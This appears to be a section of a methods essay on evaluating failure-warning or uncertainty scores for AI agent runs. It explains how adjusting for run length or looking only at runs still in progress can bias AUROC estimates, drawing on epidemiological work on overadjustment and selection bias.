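In the first section's example of 200 runs, a warning appeared in 90% of the long runs, which mostly failed, and in 10% of the short ones, which mostly succeeded. Once length was known, the warning didn't seem to help predict failure.

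These numbers fit two explanations. In the first, the long runs are attempts at a hard task, the short runs are attempts at an easy one, and the warning responds only to the type of task. In the second, all 200 runs are attempts at the same task by the same model, and the warning detects an early error in 100 of them. In 90 of those 100, the agent then gets stuck in a loop, which makes the run long and likely to fail.

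| Explanation | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, length fixed | AUROC, task and model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task makes runs long | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Early error makes runs long | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Holding the task and model fixed distinguishes a useless warning from one that detects the cause of the failure, whereas holding length fixed gives 0.50 for both.

Epidemiologists call this problem overadjustment. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define it as controlling for a variable on the causal path between an exposure and its outcome, or for a variable that reflects such a step. In their data on about 10 million US births, babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die in the first month, but the ratio fell to 2.03 after they adjusted for birth weight. Smoking can harm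 the baby's growth, which affects both birth weight and survival, so the adjustment may have removed part of the harm they wanted to measure. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, economists call such variables "bad controls".

Overadjustment can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated a population in which education lowered the rate of smoking but raised the risk of breast cancer in other ways. Education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall, but the estimate rose to 13 points after adjustment for smoking, because the adjustment removed the benefit of smoking less. Similarly, an error might lead an agent to run extra tests that often let it recover. Comparing only runs of equal length would then make the error look more harmful than it is.

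Smit and colleagues also count adjusting for a consequence of the outcome as a form of overadjustment. A run's actual length can be such a consequence, because an agent can stop once it has solved the task.

These studies concern causal effects, whereas an uncertainty score only has to predict failure. Adjusting for length is therefore a legitimate way to test whether a score improves on predictions made from step count alone. A score that fails this test may still detect errors. In the second explanation above, the warning adds nothing once the run's final length is known, but it can appear at step 5, long before anyone knows that length.

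Comparing runs of the same task by the same model is safer than adjusting for length. The task and model are set before the run starts, so holding them fixed can't remove the effects of an error the agent makes during the run. But a score that merely counts steps could still do well in this comparison, so a claim that an agent recognises its own errors also requires comparing the score with the number of steps and tokens used so far.

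### Runs still in progress

Comparing runs at the same step avoids using their final length, but it excludes runs that have already ended, which can create an association between two variables that were unrelated at the start.

Suppose an agent attempts one task 100 times. Half of the runs contain a fatal error. Independently, the agent works quickly in half of the runs and thoroughly in the other half. Only quick runs without an error end before step 20:

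| Style | Error | Runs | Outcome | Still going at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | No | 25 | Success | No |
| Quick | Yes | 25 | Failure | Yes |
| Thorough | No | 25 | Success | Yes |
| Thorough | Yes | 25 | Failure | Yes |

A score that gives quick runs higher uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.50 over all 100 runs, because quick and slow runs succeed equally often. Among the 75 runs still going at step 20, its AUROC is 0.75, because the quick runs that succeed have already finished and the ones left all fail. Holding the task and model fixed doesn't prevent this, since all 100 runs share the same task and model.

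The same kind of selection affects medical trials that compare only the patients who have survived so far. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, construct a hypothetical breast cancer trial in which half of the patients in each group have a less dangerous type of tumour that also responds to the treatment. Under the death and recurrence rates they assume, about 60% of the treated patients who remain free of disease after five years have this type, compared with 57% of the untreated ones, so the remaining patients in the two groups are no longer alike.

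The association with style is real and useful to an operator at step 20, but it doesn't show that working quickly causes errors, and the score's accuracy may differ at step 1. To test whether a score detects errors, researchers can compare runs of the same task by the same model at a fixed step before any of them has ended. If the signal appears only after some runs have ended, they can report how many of those succeeded and failed, and limit the result to the runs still going.
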